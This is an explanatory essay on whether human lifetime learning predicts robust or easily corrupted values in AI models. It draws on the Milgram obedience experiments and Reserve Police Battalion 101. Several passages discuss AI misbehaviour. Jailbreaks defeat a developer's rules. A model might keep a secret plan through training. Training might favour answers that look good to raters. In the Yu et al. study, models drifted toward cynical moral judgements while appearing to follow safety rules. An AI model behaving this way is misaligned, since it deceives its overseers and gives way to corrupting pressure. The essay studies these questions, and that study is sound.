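# Does human lifetime learning predict robust good values in AI models or easily corrupted ones?

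## The analogy between a human lifetime and an AI training run

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on aims their developers and users would approve of. This is difficult partly because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Developers run a learning process over an enormous amount of data and then examine the result. To forecast what a more capable model would value, researchers have therefore relied on comparisons with learning processes whose results are already known. The two main comparisons are with biological evolution, which produced the human species, and with what a single person learns between birth and adulthood, which produces an adult with particular values.

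People who compare AI training to evolution tend to expect AI systems with aims nobody intended, because natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes and yet produced a species that uses contraception. People who compare it to a human upbringing are usually more optimistic, pointing out that most children grow up decent. But ordinary upbringing also produced the clerks, soldiers and neighbours who took part in the atrocities of the twentieth century, so even someone who fully accepts the comparison with a human lifetime may not know whether to be reassured by it.

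### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable settings called weights, many billions of them in the best-known chatbots. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

The first stage of training is pretraining, on a very large body of mostly human text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program uses calculus to find the direction to move each weight to reduce that error, then moves all the weights a tiny distance that way, a procedure called gradient descent. After trillions of words, the model can continue a physics lecture, a sermon or a racist rant with about equal fluency.

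To turn such a model into an assistant, developers next fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant answers well and declines dangerous requests. The training method can be the same as before, applied to new data. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Sometimes the scores are based on the judgments of human raters, who compare pairs of answers. In that case, a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences and does most of the scoring. For mathematics and programming, an automatic test can supply the score.

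After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains it again. A conversation changes only the text the model is working from.

### Evolution as the comparison

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes and rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In both cases, an outer process searches for and finds an inner one. Natural selection found the workings of the human brain, and gradient descent finds the trained model. In the version Byrnes attacks, the outer process also does the real design work, so the people who launched it don't know how the result functions. The inner process is also the whole intelligent system in that version, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for more generations of natural selection.

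Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the most prominent defenders of the comparison. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles, because developers train a model until it produces the behaviour they want, without knowing which internal structures produce it.

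Soares gave the standard illustration on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Human ancestors had a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat healthily in their environment. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people wanted and what had been good for them was small for most of history and became large once technology gave people more options. By the same reasoning, a model's helpfulness today is weak evidence about how a much more capable successor would behave. Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) compares taking comfort from present-day models to taking comfort from the fact that squirrels reproduce well and have not invented birth control, which nobody should have expected them to do.

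### A lifetime as the comparison

The main objection to comparing AI training with evolution is that natural selection acts on genes. Genes shape a brain's learning rules and innate drives, and the brain then learns from its surroundings for decades. Selection never directly adjusts a belief or a loyalty. Gradient descent comes much closer to doing so, because it changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour, as experience changes the connections in a person's brain.

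In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) roughly estimates how much faster people learn than evolution changes their genes. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Nearly all of this learning is lost at death, but people pass some of it on through culture, which Pope treats as training data for the next generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives this way, culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope was arguing against a different forecast, the "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities advance suddenly and alignment with human values doesn't keep up, but his account of how people learn is just as relevant to how values form. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy,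 according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope applies this analogy to junk food by treating ancestral and modern people as separate training runs on different data. Modern people learn to eat with sweets around them from infancy, and find them rewarding each time, rather than first meeting them after learning to eat in the ancestral environment. In Pope's view, the contrast between ancestral and modern people is therefore weak evidence about how one trained mind behaves when its surroundings change.

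The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could never have given people the goal of spreading their genes as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, is exposed to the concepts of honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before developers try to make it honest or helpful. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape the model's goals, but he grants that a system can have an accurate concept of honesty without being motivated by it.

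In Byrnes's preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the program code, a lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution. The analogy also extends to language models.

| In a human life | In an AI model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, with its learning rules and innate drives | Training code and scoring rule | Engineers have no full list of the human drives |
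| Language, culture and everyday experience | Pretraining text | A child acts and has a body; a model in pretraining only predicts |
| Reward and punishment | Human ratings and automatic scores | Some of a child's rewards arise inside the body |
| Schooling, or training for a job | Fine-tuning | Developers choose every example |
| The situation an adult is in today | The prompt and the conversation so far | The adult keeps learning from it; a released model's weights usually stay fixed |

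The bottom row is easy to overlook. An order from a superior or a crowd of jeering friends acts on an adult in the moment, as a prompt acts on a model, while years inside an organisation are more like further training. Evidence about one kind of pressure does not necessarily apply to the other.

Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also proposed a mechanism by which reward could turn into a lasting value. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* summarises it with an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuits fire, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. After many repetitions the person has a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is near. On this theory, a set of values is a collection of such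 influences. Once they exist, they need not track reward. Most people, for example, would refuse a machine that offered endless pleasure at the cost of a relative's life.

The lifetime comparison is weaker evidence about AI than its use in debate suggests. Pope acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says he does not find human learning all that informative about AI, just far more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

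### The hopeful inference

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who studies the internals of models, use the comparison to argue for optimism. Byrnes (2023) quotes the central passage at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose write that parents and teachers have only "crude and error-prone tools". Parents and teachers can set an example, reward and punish, but they cannot open up a child's brain and work out which connections to change. Most people nonetheless absorb their culture's values and turn out reasonably prosocial, meaning inclined to help others and respect shared rules. Pope and Belrose infer that better tools should achieve more with AI.

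Developers do have better tools. They can inspect every weight in a model, calculate which changes would make a desired behaviour more likely, and decide what the model sees. They can also put it in the same situation thousands of times, with its memory reset each time, which no psychologist can do with a person. Pope and Belrose also argue that a model could not easily keep a secret plan through training, because gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for the task at hand. They estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Pope had earlier put the risk of "doom" at around 5% in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), on the grounds that human values form in a fairly simple way and by principles close to those of present-day machine learning.

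Pope and Belrose call human alignment "highly imperfect" because many people are selfish or antisocial when they can get away with it, cultural norms drift for better or worse, and children defy their parents just to rebel. They attribute these failures to crude tools for instilling values, and so see them as a reason for hope about AI. That inference deserves more scrutiny. A man who is kind at home and vicious in a mob may have had an excellent upbringing. If his trouble lies in how learned values respond to circumstances, better tools for instilling values might not fix it. Byrnes objects instead that decent adults owe their decency largely to innate drives rather than upbringing.

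Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, accepted much of the case in a comment on Byrnes's essay, including the list of advantages that developers have. But he worried that training may favour answers that look good to raters over answers that are good, in which case more precise training methods would only instil the wrong behaviour more precisely. He also did not find the human example especially reassuring, because many people become addicted to things, which he interpreted as forming drives around the reward circuitry itself.

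Belrose replied to Byrnes in the same thread that her arguments cover any system that developers align by directly adjusting its internals. She added that even developers who could only write prompts would be better placed than parents, because they can run controlled experiments.

Progress with actual models has since made some researchers more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article nevertheless describes the biggest problems as still open.

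### The opposite inference

The premise that most people absorb the values of their culture applies to children raised in a tolerant town and to those raised in a society organised around persecution. If models learn as people do, they should pick up cruelty from cruel surroundings about as readily as kindness from kind ones, and they may stay open to influence after training, as people do in adulthood. On this worried reading, the lifetime comparison predicts corruption, a shift from decent to harmful conduct or values, by routes familiar from human history. The evolution comparison instead predicts aims so strange that no human would recognise them.

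Several of Pope's own claims support the worry that AI values are easily corrupted. He expects a model's values to depend far more on its data than on its architecture. He also holds that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations, which is reassuring only if the examples are good. He considers it risky for AI systems to repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human-compatible values. He thought this risk was manageable, partly because any one portion of a huge and varied body of text is unlikely to undo a model's alignment. Later work on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad harmful behaviour, showed that a small set of bad examples late in training is a harder case.

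Attackers can also use the developers' superior tools. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can calculate which ones to alter, which a recruiter for a violent movement cannot do with the connections in a recruit's brain. The disagreement over jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, also concerns control by people other than the developer. Pope and Belrose dismissed jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, since a jailbreak is itself a way for a human to control an AI. Marks answered that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist abuse, whatever the input, and that a little pressure was enough to defeat this. In Marks's view, the attacker had succeeded at alignment and the developer had failed. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is about how easily a model can be controlled and the second is about how robust its values are. A person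 whom any stranger could talk into anything would be very easy to control but would not have robust values.

Michael Dale and Bradford Saad argue more generally in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They doubt that human preferences are the right target, so their concern would apply even if a model's values never shifted.

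### Conduct, stated attitudes and endorsed values

Much of the evidence about corruption shows that people did something terrible, but it less often shows what they valued while they did it. If a salesman at a firm that cheats its customers pushes misleading contracts because his manager sits at the next desk, that shows his conduct. If he says in a survey a year later that customers ought to read the small print, that is a stated attitude, which he may half believe or may only be using to excuse himself. If he then moves to an honest firm, where nobody asks him to cheat, and teaches a junior colleague to sell misleading contracts because he thinks business should work that way, he endorses the value, since he stands by it on reflection without the pressure and acts on it in a new setting.

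Each step needs separate evidence. If people stop behaving a certain way when the manager leaves the room, that suggests they were responding to pressure. On a survey, they may give whatever answer is safe. The best evidence that they endorse a value is that they act on it when doing so requires a sacrifice, when nobody is watching, or years later.

AI models have the same three levels, but the top one is harder to reach. Conduct is what a model outputs or does under a given prompt. Its stated attitudes are its answers to questions about what it cares about. Training shapes these answers as it does any other output, so a model can give good answers and act otherwise. The nearest thing to an endorsed value is a disposition that holds across many different prompts and tasks, including ones unlike anything in training, and that persists when the model has no sign that it is being tested. A change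 in the weights doesn't establish that such a disposition has changed, since fine-tuning always alters the weights but may instil only a narrow habit. A prompt can also transform conduct without changing the weights.

### Four questions about robustness

"Robust" covers several properties that evidence can test separately.

1. Do most learners acquire good values in the first place? For people this is a matter of how common decency is under ordinary upbringing. For models it concerns how reliably a training method gives the intended result when developers repeat it.
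2. Do the values survive later pressure? The pressure may last an hour or a decade. Byrnes thinks the long version matters more for AI, because he expects future systems to go on learning in their jobs, as the founder of a company must. The test he proposes is whether values change over years, not whether they change after reading the morning paper.
3. Do they carry over to new situations? This is where the evolution comparison bites hardest. Carlsmith judges that the good behaviour of existing models has generalised fairly well, though not perfectly, and complains that worried observers count the failures and ignore the successes.
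4. Can anyone restore them once they are lost? Here models have an advantage with no human counterpart. As Belrose notes, developers can roll a model back to an earlier state. They first have to notice that something has gone wrong, and a saved copy is no help if the fault was there when they saved it.

A learner can acquire good values without keeping them under pressure, and can withstand one kind of pressure but not another. Almost everyone in a population might acquire decent values, then lose them within months under a bad government. A model might resist every hostile prompt but be corrupted by a few hundred training examples. Pope and Belrose observe that most people turn out reasonably prosocial, which is evidence about how people acquire values, gathered mostly in fairly ordinary circumstances. It is much weaker evidence that those values survive pressure, which must also be true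 for the observation to be as reassuring as Pope and Belrose find it.

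## Milgram's obedience experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested how far ordinary adults would go in hurting a stranger when a scientist told them to. Participants had learned since childhood that it is wrong to hurt someone against his will, so the results bear on whether existing values survive pressure. Each session lasted less than an hour, so if human lifetime learning is compared to AI training, the pressure was closer to a prompt than to further training.

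### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version. Forty men aged 20 to 50, among them postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers, volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each received $4.50 to keep whatever happened. Each met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role. The accountant, as the learner, was strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

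The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. For every wrong answer, he had to press a switch on a shock generator, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". The generator was fake, though each teacher felt a real 45-volt shock from it beforehand. In a practice round before the main test, he gave seven supposed shocks of up to 105 volts.

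In this first version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no further sound. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended and the teacher faced no penalty.

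Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they expected about 1% of people to reach 450 volts. In fact 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. The other 14 gave their last shock between 300 and 375 volts. In most later versions the learner protested aloud and, at 150 volts, demanded to be let out. This hardly changed the total, and 25 of 40 still went to 450 volts.

### What raised and lowered obedience

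Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. The versions below show how widely the results varied.

| What happened in this version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, protesting aloud | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
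| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Obedience fell as the victim came closer, and it fell further when the experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone. When two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to continue, 36 of 40 people followed their example and defied the experimenter, even though he was still in the room urging them on. But people who only had to assist almost always kept going. The historian Christopher Browning later drew on these results to help explain why German policemen shot Jewish civilians.

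The people in these experiments were not looking for an excuse to hurt someone. When they could choose the shock level themselves, all but one stopped short of the maximum. In one of the two versions that *Meta-Milgram* leaves out, the learner asked for the shocks to continue but the experimenter said to stop, and all 20 teachers stopped.

Smaller differences between versions are less reliable. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors playing the experimenter and the learner. The first time, 26 of 40 people went to the end, and the second time 20 of 40 did, so casting or chance can produce a gap of 15 percentage points. The drop was only slightly larger when Milgram moved the study from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 obeyed. Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together and found independent effects for eight factors, including the learner's distance,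 the experimenter's absence and peers' refusal. The setting and the teacher's sex were not among the eight.

Across the 21 versions, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to the end. This is a fairer summary than the famous 65%, but it depends on which versions Milgram chose to run, so it does not measure a general human tendency to obey. The 65% may also reflect Milgram's choices, since *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites historical work suggesting that he refined the procedure until it produced high compliance.

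### Small steps as an explanation

One explanation for Milgram's results is gradual commitment. The first switch supposedly gave a shock so weak that it only signaled a wrong answer, and each later switch gave one only slightly stronger. A man who refused to give 300 volts would have had to ask himself why 285 had been acceptable, and he had only seconds between decisions.

The points at which people stopped give this explanation mixed support. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed eight of the versions and found that in every one refusal was most likely at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Versions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, and no other voltage showed this pattern. The learner's growing expressions of pain had no comparable effect. Packer concludes that the people who refused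 thought the learner's right to leave overrode the experimenter's orders. If so, they were responding to a moral reason, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people continued without noticing where they were heading.

The results after 150 volts fit gradual commitment better. *New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017) notes that the overwhelming majority of those who pressed the tenth switch went on to the thirtieth. But the people most inclined to refuse had already left by then, so this would have happened even if earlier steps had no effect on later ones. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask some people to begin at a high voltage. None of Milgram's versions did this, so they cannot show how much the small steps contributed. The steps were clearly not enough on their own, since the teachers who chose their own level had the same 30 switches.

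Better evidence comes from experiments that compare people who take a small step first with people who don't. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety billboard on their front lawns. About 17% of those who received only this request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a small road-safety sign. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Later studies found a much weaker effect on average. Meta-analyses from the 1980s found a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, equivalent to raising agreement from 45% to 55% at the low end and from 40% to 60% at the high end. Nearly half of the studies in one of these meta-analyses, by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, showed no effect or the opposite one.

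Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported a similar pattern for dishonesty in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016). Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies, and in some rounds they earned more if the partner's estimate was too high. Their exaggerations grew over the rounds when lying paid them, but not when it benefited only the partner. In the participants whose brains were scanned, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as the lying went on, and larger declines preceded larger increases in dishonesty. This comes closer to showing that repetition itself makes a bad act easier, because nobody told the participants to go further. But it is an imperfect match for Milgram's teachers, who gained nothing by continuing.

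Small steps therefore probably helped, but a foot-in-the-door effect of the usual size could not by itself have raised the obedience rate from the predicted 1% to 65%. The experimenter's presence seems to have mattered more. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes an analysis that sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping required confronting the experimenter. An average of about 55% of people went to the end in versions where it did, compared with about 11% where it did not. Milgram thought that people dreaded seeming rude or arrogant.

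### Later replications

Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a shortened procedure that ends at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's teachers who passed that point went on to the maximum. In Burger's study 70% were prepared to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the corresponding version of Milgram's experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Burger did not reproduce the strong effect Milgram found when other teachers refused. After watching another teacher refuse, 63% of Burger's participants were still willing to continue. This may be because Burger used one refusing teacher and Milgram used two.

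Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues used the shortened procedure in Poland for *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), and 90% of 80 people pressed the last of the ten switches. In Grzyb and Doliński's 2025 experiment, the rate was the same (36 of 40), even though the researchers had told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their money. When participants had first taught the learner the material themselves, 31 of 40 reached the last switch. That drop could be due to chance, but these participants needed more prompting. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people were as willing to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

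These studies make it unlikely that Milgram's results were specific to America in the early 1960s. But the Polish figure of 90% does not show that people have become more obedient. The shortened procedure covers only the first third of the switches, and for the 2025 experiment Grzyb and Dolinski also removed the learner's demand to be released, which had prompted most refusals at that stage in Milgram's versions.

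### Doubts about the original experiments

If the teachers thought the shocks were fake, they did not believe they were doing anything wrong. The evidence on whether they thought so is contested. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. According to PsyPost's account of the paper, most obedient teachers justified themselves afterwards by saying they had not thought the learner was really being harmed.

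In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reply that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so distressed by shocks they knew to be fake. In the first version of the experiment, participants rated the pain of the last shocks they gave at an average of 13.4 out of 14. Someone who gave a stranger painful shocks also has a strong reason to claim afterward that he saw through the deception, so his doubts may be an excuse. Some of the doubt was probably real and made it easier for some participants to obey, but it does not account for most of the result.

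The sessions were also less orderly than Milgram's description suggests. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that the experimenter sometimes went beyond the four prompts and used further arguments to keep people going, so some people Milgram counted as obedient had faced more pressure than the script allowed. In *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, Petrova (2026) describes an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 recorded sessions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps, such as reading the question and announcing the voltage. Obedient teachers got at least one step wrong in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused, up to the point where they stopped. Obedient teachers most often broke the rules by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which guaranteed another wrong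 answer. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

These recordings are relevant to the main alternative to Milgram's explanation. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel fully responsible. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012) argue instead that people commit atrocities when they identify with an authority who presents vicious acts as virtuous. On this "engaged followership" view, Milgram's teachers continued because they believed in the science and wanted to help, and stopped when they identified more with the learner.

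The wording of the prompts gives this view some support. The first three are closer to requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they often worked. The fourth is a plain order, and people who heard it always refused. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that the fourth prompt also contradicted what participants had been told about being free to leave, so participants may have been rebelling against a broken promise. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) also report supporting evidence in *Shock Treatment*. They had outside observers estimate how far each version of the experiment would make people identify with the experimenter, and the estimates correlated strongly with how many obeyed. They acknowledge that this is evidence after the fact, because Milgram never measured identification.

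Direct tests have given engaged followership less support. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) found that people completed more of an unpleasant online task when the researchers presented it as neuroscience than as social science. The difference appeared in two studies but failed to replicate in a third. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar ordered participants to give another person real, mildly painful shocks, so disbelief was not a problem. People who identified strongly with the experimenter were no less likely to refuse than people who did not. The recordings also count against engaged followership, since teachers devoted to the science would presumably have taken more care to let the learner hear the questions. A belief in science may have brought people into the laboratory and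 kept some of them there, but it does not fully explain what they did.

### Whether anyone's values changed

Milgram measured conduct, and nobody tested the participants' moral views before and after a session, so any claim about their values must rest on how they behaved and what they told the experimenter. Most of this evidence suggests that their values did not change. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and afterwards they were anxious to explain that they had not enjoyed giving the shocks. Many called the experiment senseless but kept pressing the switches. Milgram concluded that they were often acting against their own values. According to The Psychologist, the sociologist Matthew Hollander found acts of resistance in recordings of 117 sessions, including among people who went to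 the end.

The teachers' behavior also changed back when the pressure eased. Milgram later reported that when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some teachers assured him that they were raising the voltage while secretly giving the weakest shock. They would not openly defy the experimenter, but they would deceive him to spare the learner. This is strong evidence both that they still cared about the learner and that caring was not enough to protect him.

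There are a few signs of something more. For example, one teacher reported being "disgusted" with the learner for not cooperating, which Niemi and her co-authors interpret as blaming the victim. A person who did this every day for a year might come to believe the excuse, but a single session cannot show whether that would happen. The engaged followership account also does not imply that the teachers' values changed, since it holds that they acted on a respect for science they already had.

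### The argument that stable virtues are rare

Some philosophers, known as situationists, have drawn a broader conclusion about character from experiments like Milgram's. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), argued that people habitually explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better, and that character traits as ordinarily understood may not exist. John Doris made a more qualified case in *Lack of Character* (2002). A compassionate person is supposed to act compassionately across the wide range of situations that call for it. If many people had such a trait, minor changes in circumstances should make little difference to whether they help or harm. Since minor changes often make a large difference, Doris infers that few people have it. He argues that people instead have local traits, so that a man may be reliably honest with his friends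 but reliably dishonest about his expenses.

Situationists also rely on studies without any authority figure. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent trainee priests and ministers past a man slumped in a doorway, and found that 63% of those with time to spare stopped to help but only 10% of those in a hurry did. A weaker but popular example is Alice Isen and Paula Levin's 1972 study, in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had not. An attempt to repeat the result two years later failed.

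Defenders of virtue ethics reply that true virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought it took long practice and good judgement, so an experiment in which most people behave badly is no surprise. This reply may preserve virtue as an ideal, but those who make it concede that ordinary upbringing doesn't produce robust values in most people, which Pope and Belrose's hopeful version of the lifetime comparison requires.

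A more useful reply is that a single act is weak evidence of someone's character. Milgram's teachers had to choose between not harming someone and cooperating with a legitimate authority they had promised to help, and most people take both seriously. Someone who fails in a conflict designed to be hard may still be kind on nearly every other day of his life. Personality researchers have found that single actions predict one another poorly, while averages over many occasions are much more stable. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan adds that an experimenter and a participant may understand a situation differently. For instance, a teacher who sincerely thought the shocks were harmless did not show a lack of compassion by giving them.

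The situation also cannot fully explain the results, because 14 men refused in the same circumstances in which 26 obeyed. The experiments do not show whether those 14 would have refused in other settings too. The evidence fits a modest form of situationism. Most people have a real aversion to hurting others, which governs what they do when they are free to choose, but an experimenter's orders can override it within a single session. Knowing that someone is generally decent is therefore less useful than it seems for predicting how they will behave under unfamiliar pressure.

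### Moral drift within a model's conversation

Something comparable can happen to a language model while its weights stay fixed. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave several widely used models long negative narratives about subjects such as bullying, betrayal and corruption, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about right and wrong. Although the narratives contained no instruction to behave badly, accuracy fell by an average of 12–31%, with the largest drops on morally ambiguous questions and those involving vulnerable people. First-person stories had a stronger effect than similar third-person ones.

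Long and distracting text can make a model worse at many tasks, so the drop in accuracy alone would not show a shift in moral outlook. The way the answers changed is better evidence of one. Stories of bullying and abandonment mainly made the models' answers more fatalistic and less empathetic, while stories of corruption made them more cynical about institutions. In simulated conversations where the models acted as counsellors or advisers, they also treated hopelessness as normal more often, while still appearing to follow their safety rules.

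These models' situation only partly resembles Milgram's experiments, because they faced no authority and no escalating demands. It was more like spending a long evening in cynical company. A model can also commit itself gradually in a conversation, since its earlier replies become part of the text it responds to, but Yu and colleagues were testing the effect of stories. Less aligned models often changed more than better aligned ones, which suggests that training can provide some protection, much as some of Milgram's teachers resisted more than others.

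As with Milgram's teachers, the model's actions and stated judgements change under pressure, which shows little about what would persist once the pressure was gone. A model has an advantage over a person, who remembers the experiment afterwards. Unlike a change made by further training, a conversation's effect on a model ends with the conversation, unless the system saves notes from it and reads them in the next one.

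## Reserve Police Battalion 101

Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, took part in the murder of Jews in occupied Poland from July 1942 to November 1943. Milgram's teachers went home after an hour and the learner was unhurt, but the battalion's history shows what can happen to people who comply for more than a year. It is also a rare case in which the commander told his men, before the first massacre, that they could refuse to take part.

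### Who the men were

The battalion belonged to the Order Police, Germany's uniformed police force, which drafted men the army considered too old for the front. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed its membership from the postwar interrogations of 210 former members. His *One Day in Jozefow* (1991) reports that their average age was 39. More than 60% were working class, many of them dockers and lorry drivers, and most of the others were salesmen or clerks. Almost none had continued their general education past 14 or 15. EHRI's *Reserve Polizeibataillon*, an archival guide, reports that of 100 members with a recorded marital status, 99 were married and 72 had children.

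Most of the battalion's men came from in or around Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. The typical member was about 30 when Hitler took power in 1933, so he had grown up with other moral standards, unlike younger Germans who went through Nazi schools. Still, about a quarter of the men belonged to the Nazi Party, a high proportion for working-class men, and all of them had lived with official antisemitism for nine years. In the autumn of 1941, some had guarded the building where the police assembled Hamburg's Jews for deportation, and a few had escorted the trains.

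### The massacre at Józefów

The battalion reached the village of Józefów at dawn on 13 July 1942. Major Wilhelm Trapp, a 53-year-old career policeman, had orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and have his men shoot the other Jews, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp wept as he explained the orders to his men. He said he disliked the orders, but reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men came forward.

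Before the shooting began, one sergeant repeated the offer to be excused to his own men, but nobody accepted. In the forest each policeman walked beside the person he was about to shoot, made his victim lie face down, and fired at close range. Some men asked to stop after one or a few killings, and their superiors often let them. Others missed on purpose or stayed around the trucks and tried to look busy. Most of the shooters continued until dusk, and by then about 1,500 people were dead. That evening the men ate almost nothing and drank heavily.

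Trapp's offer was less clear than it sounds in summary. He addressed it to the older men, who had to decide within moments and in front of everyone, and many later claimed not to have heard it. But the men had further chances to withdraw during the day and little reason to fear severe punishment. Browning (2024), in *Ordinary Men*, an excerpt from his 1992 book on the battalion, notes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment that defendants said was inevitable.

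Gradual commitment does not explain how the killing began. Participants in Milgram's experiments started with a supposed shock of 15 volts, but most of these policemen had never fired at anyone before they were given the task of shooting defenceless people at close range. Guard duty at the deportations may have prepared a few of them.

### How the killing became routine

The battalion then moved to the northern part of the Lublin district. At Łomazy in August, auxiliaries the Germans had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the shooting, until they were too drunk to finish. More often, the battalion helped empty ghettos and force the inhabitants onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp. It also sent patrols, which the men called "Jew hunts", to find people hiding in the forests and shoot them on the spot. In November 1943 it took part in the "Harvest Festival" massacre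 of about 42,000 prisoners in three camps.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum holds the battalion responsible for shooting more than 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 others. The shooting figure covers killings up to and including the Harvest Festival massacre. It probably includes people shot by other units while the battalion stood guard, because the Security Police supplied the shooters at two of the camps.

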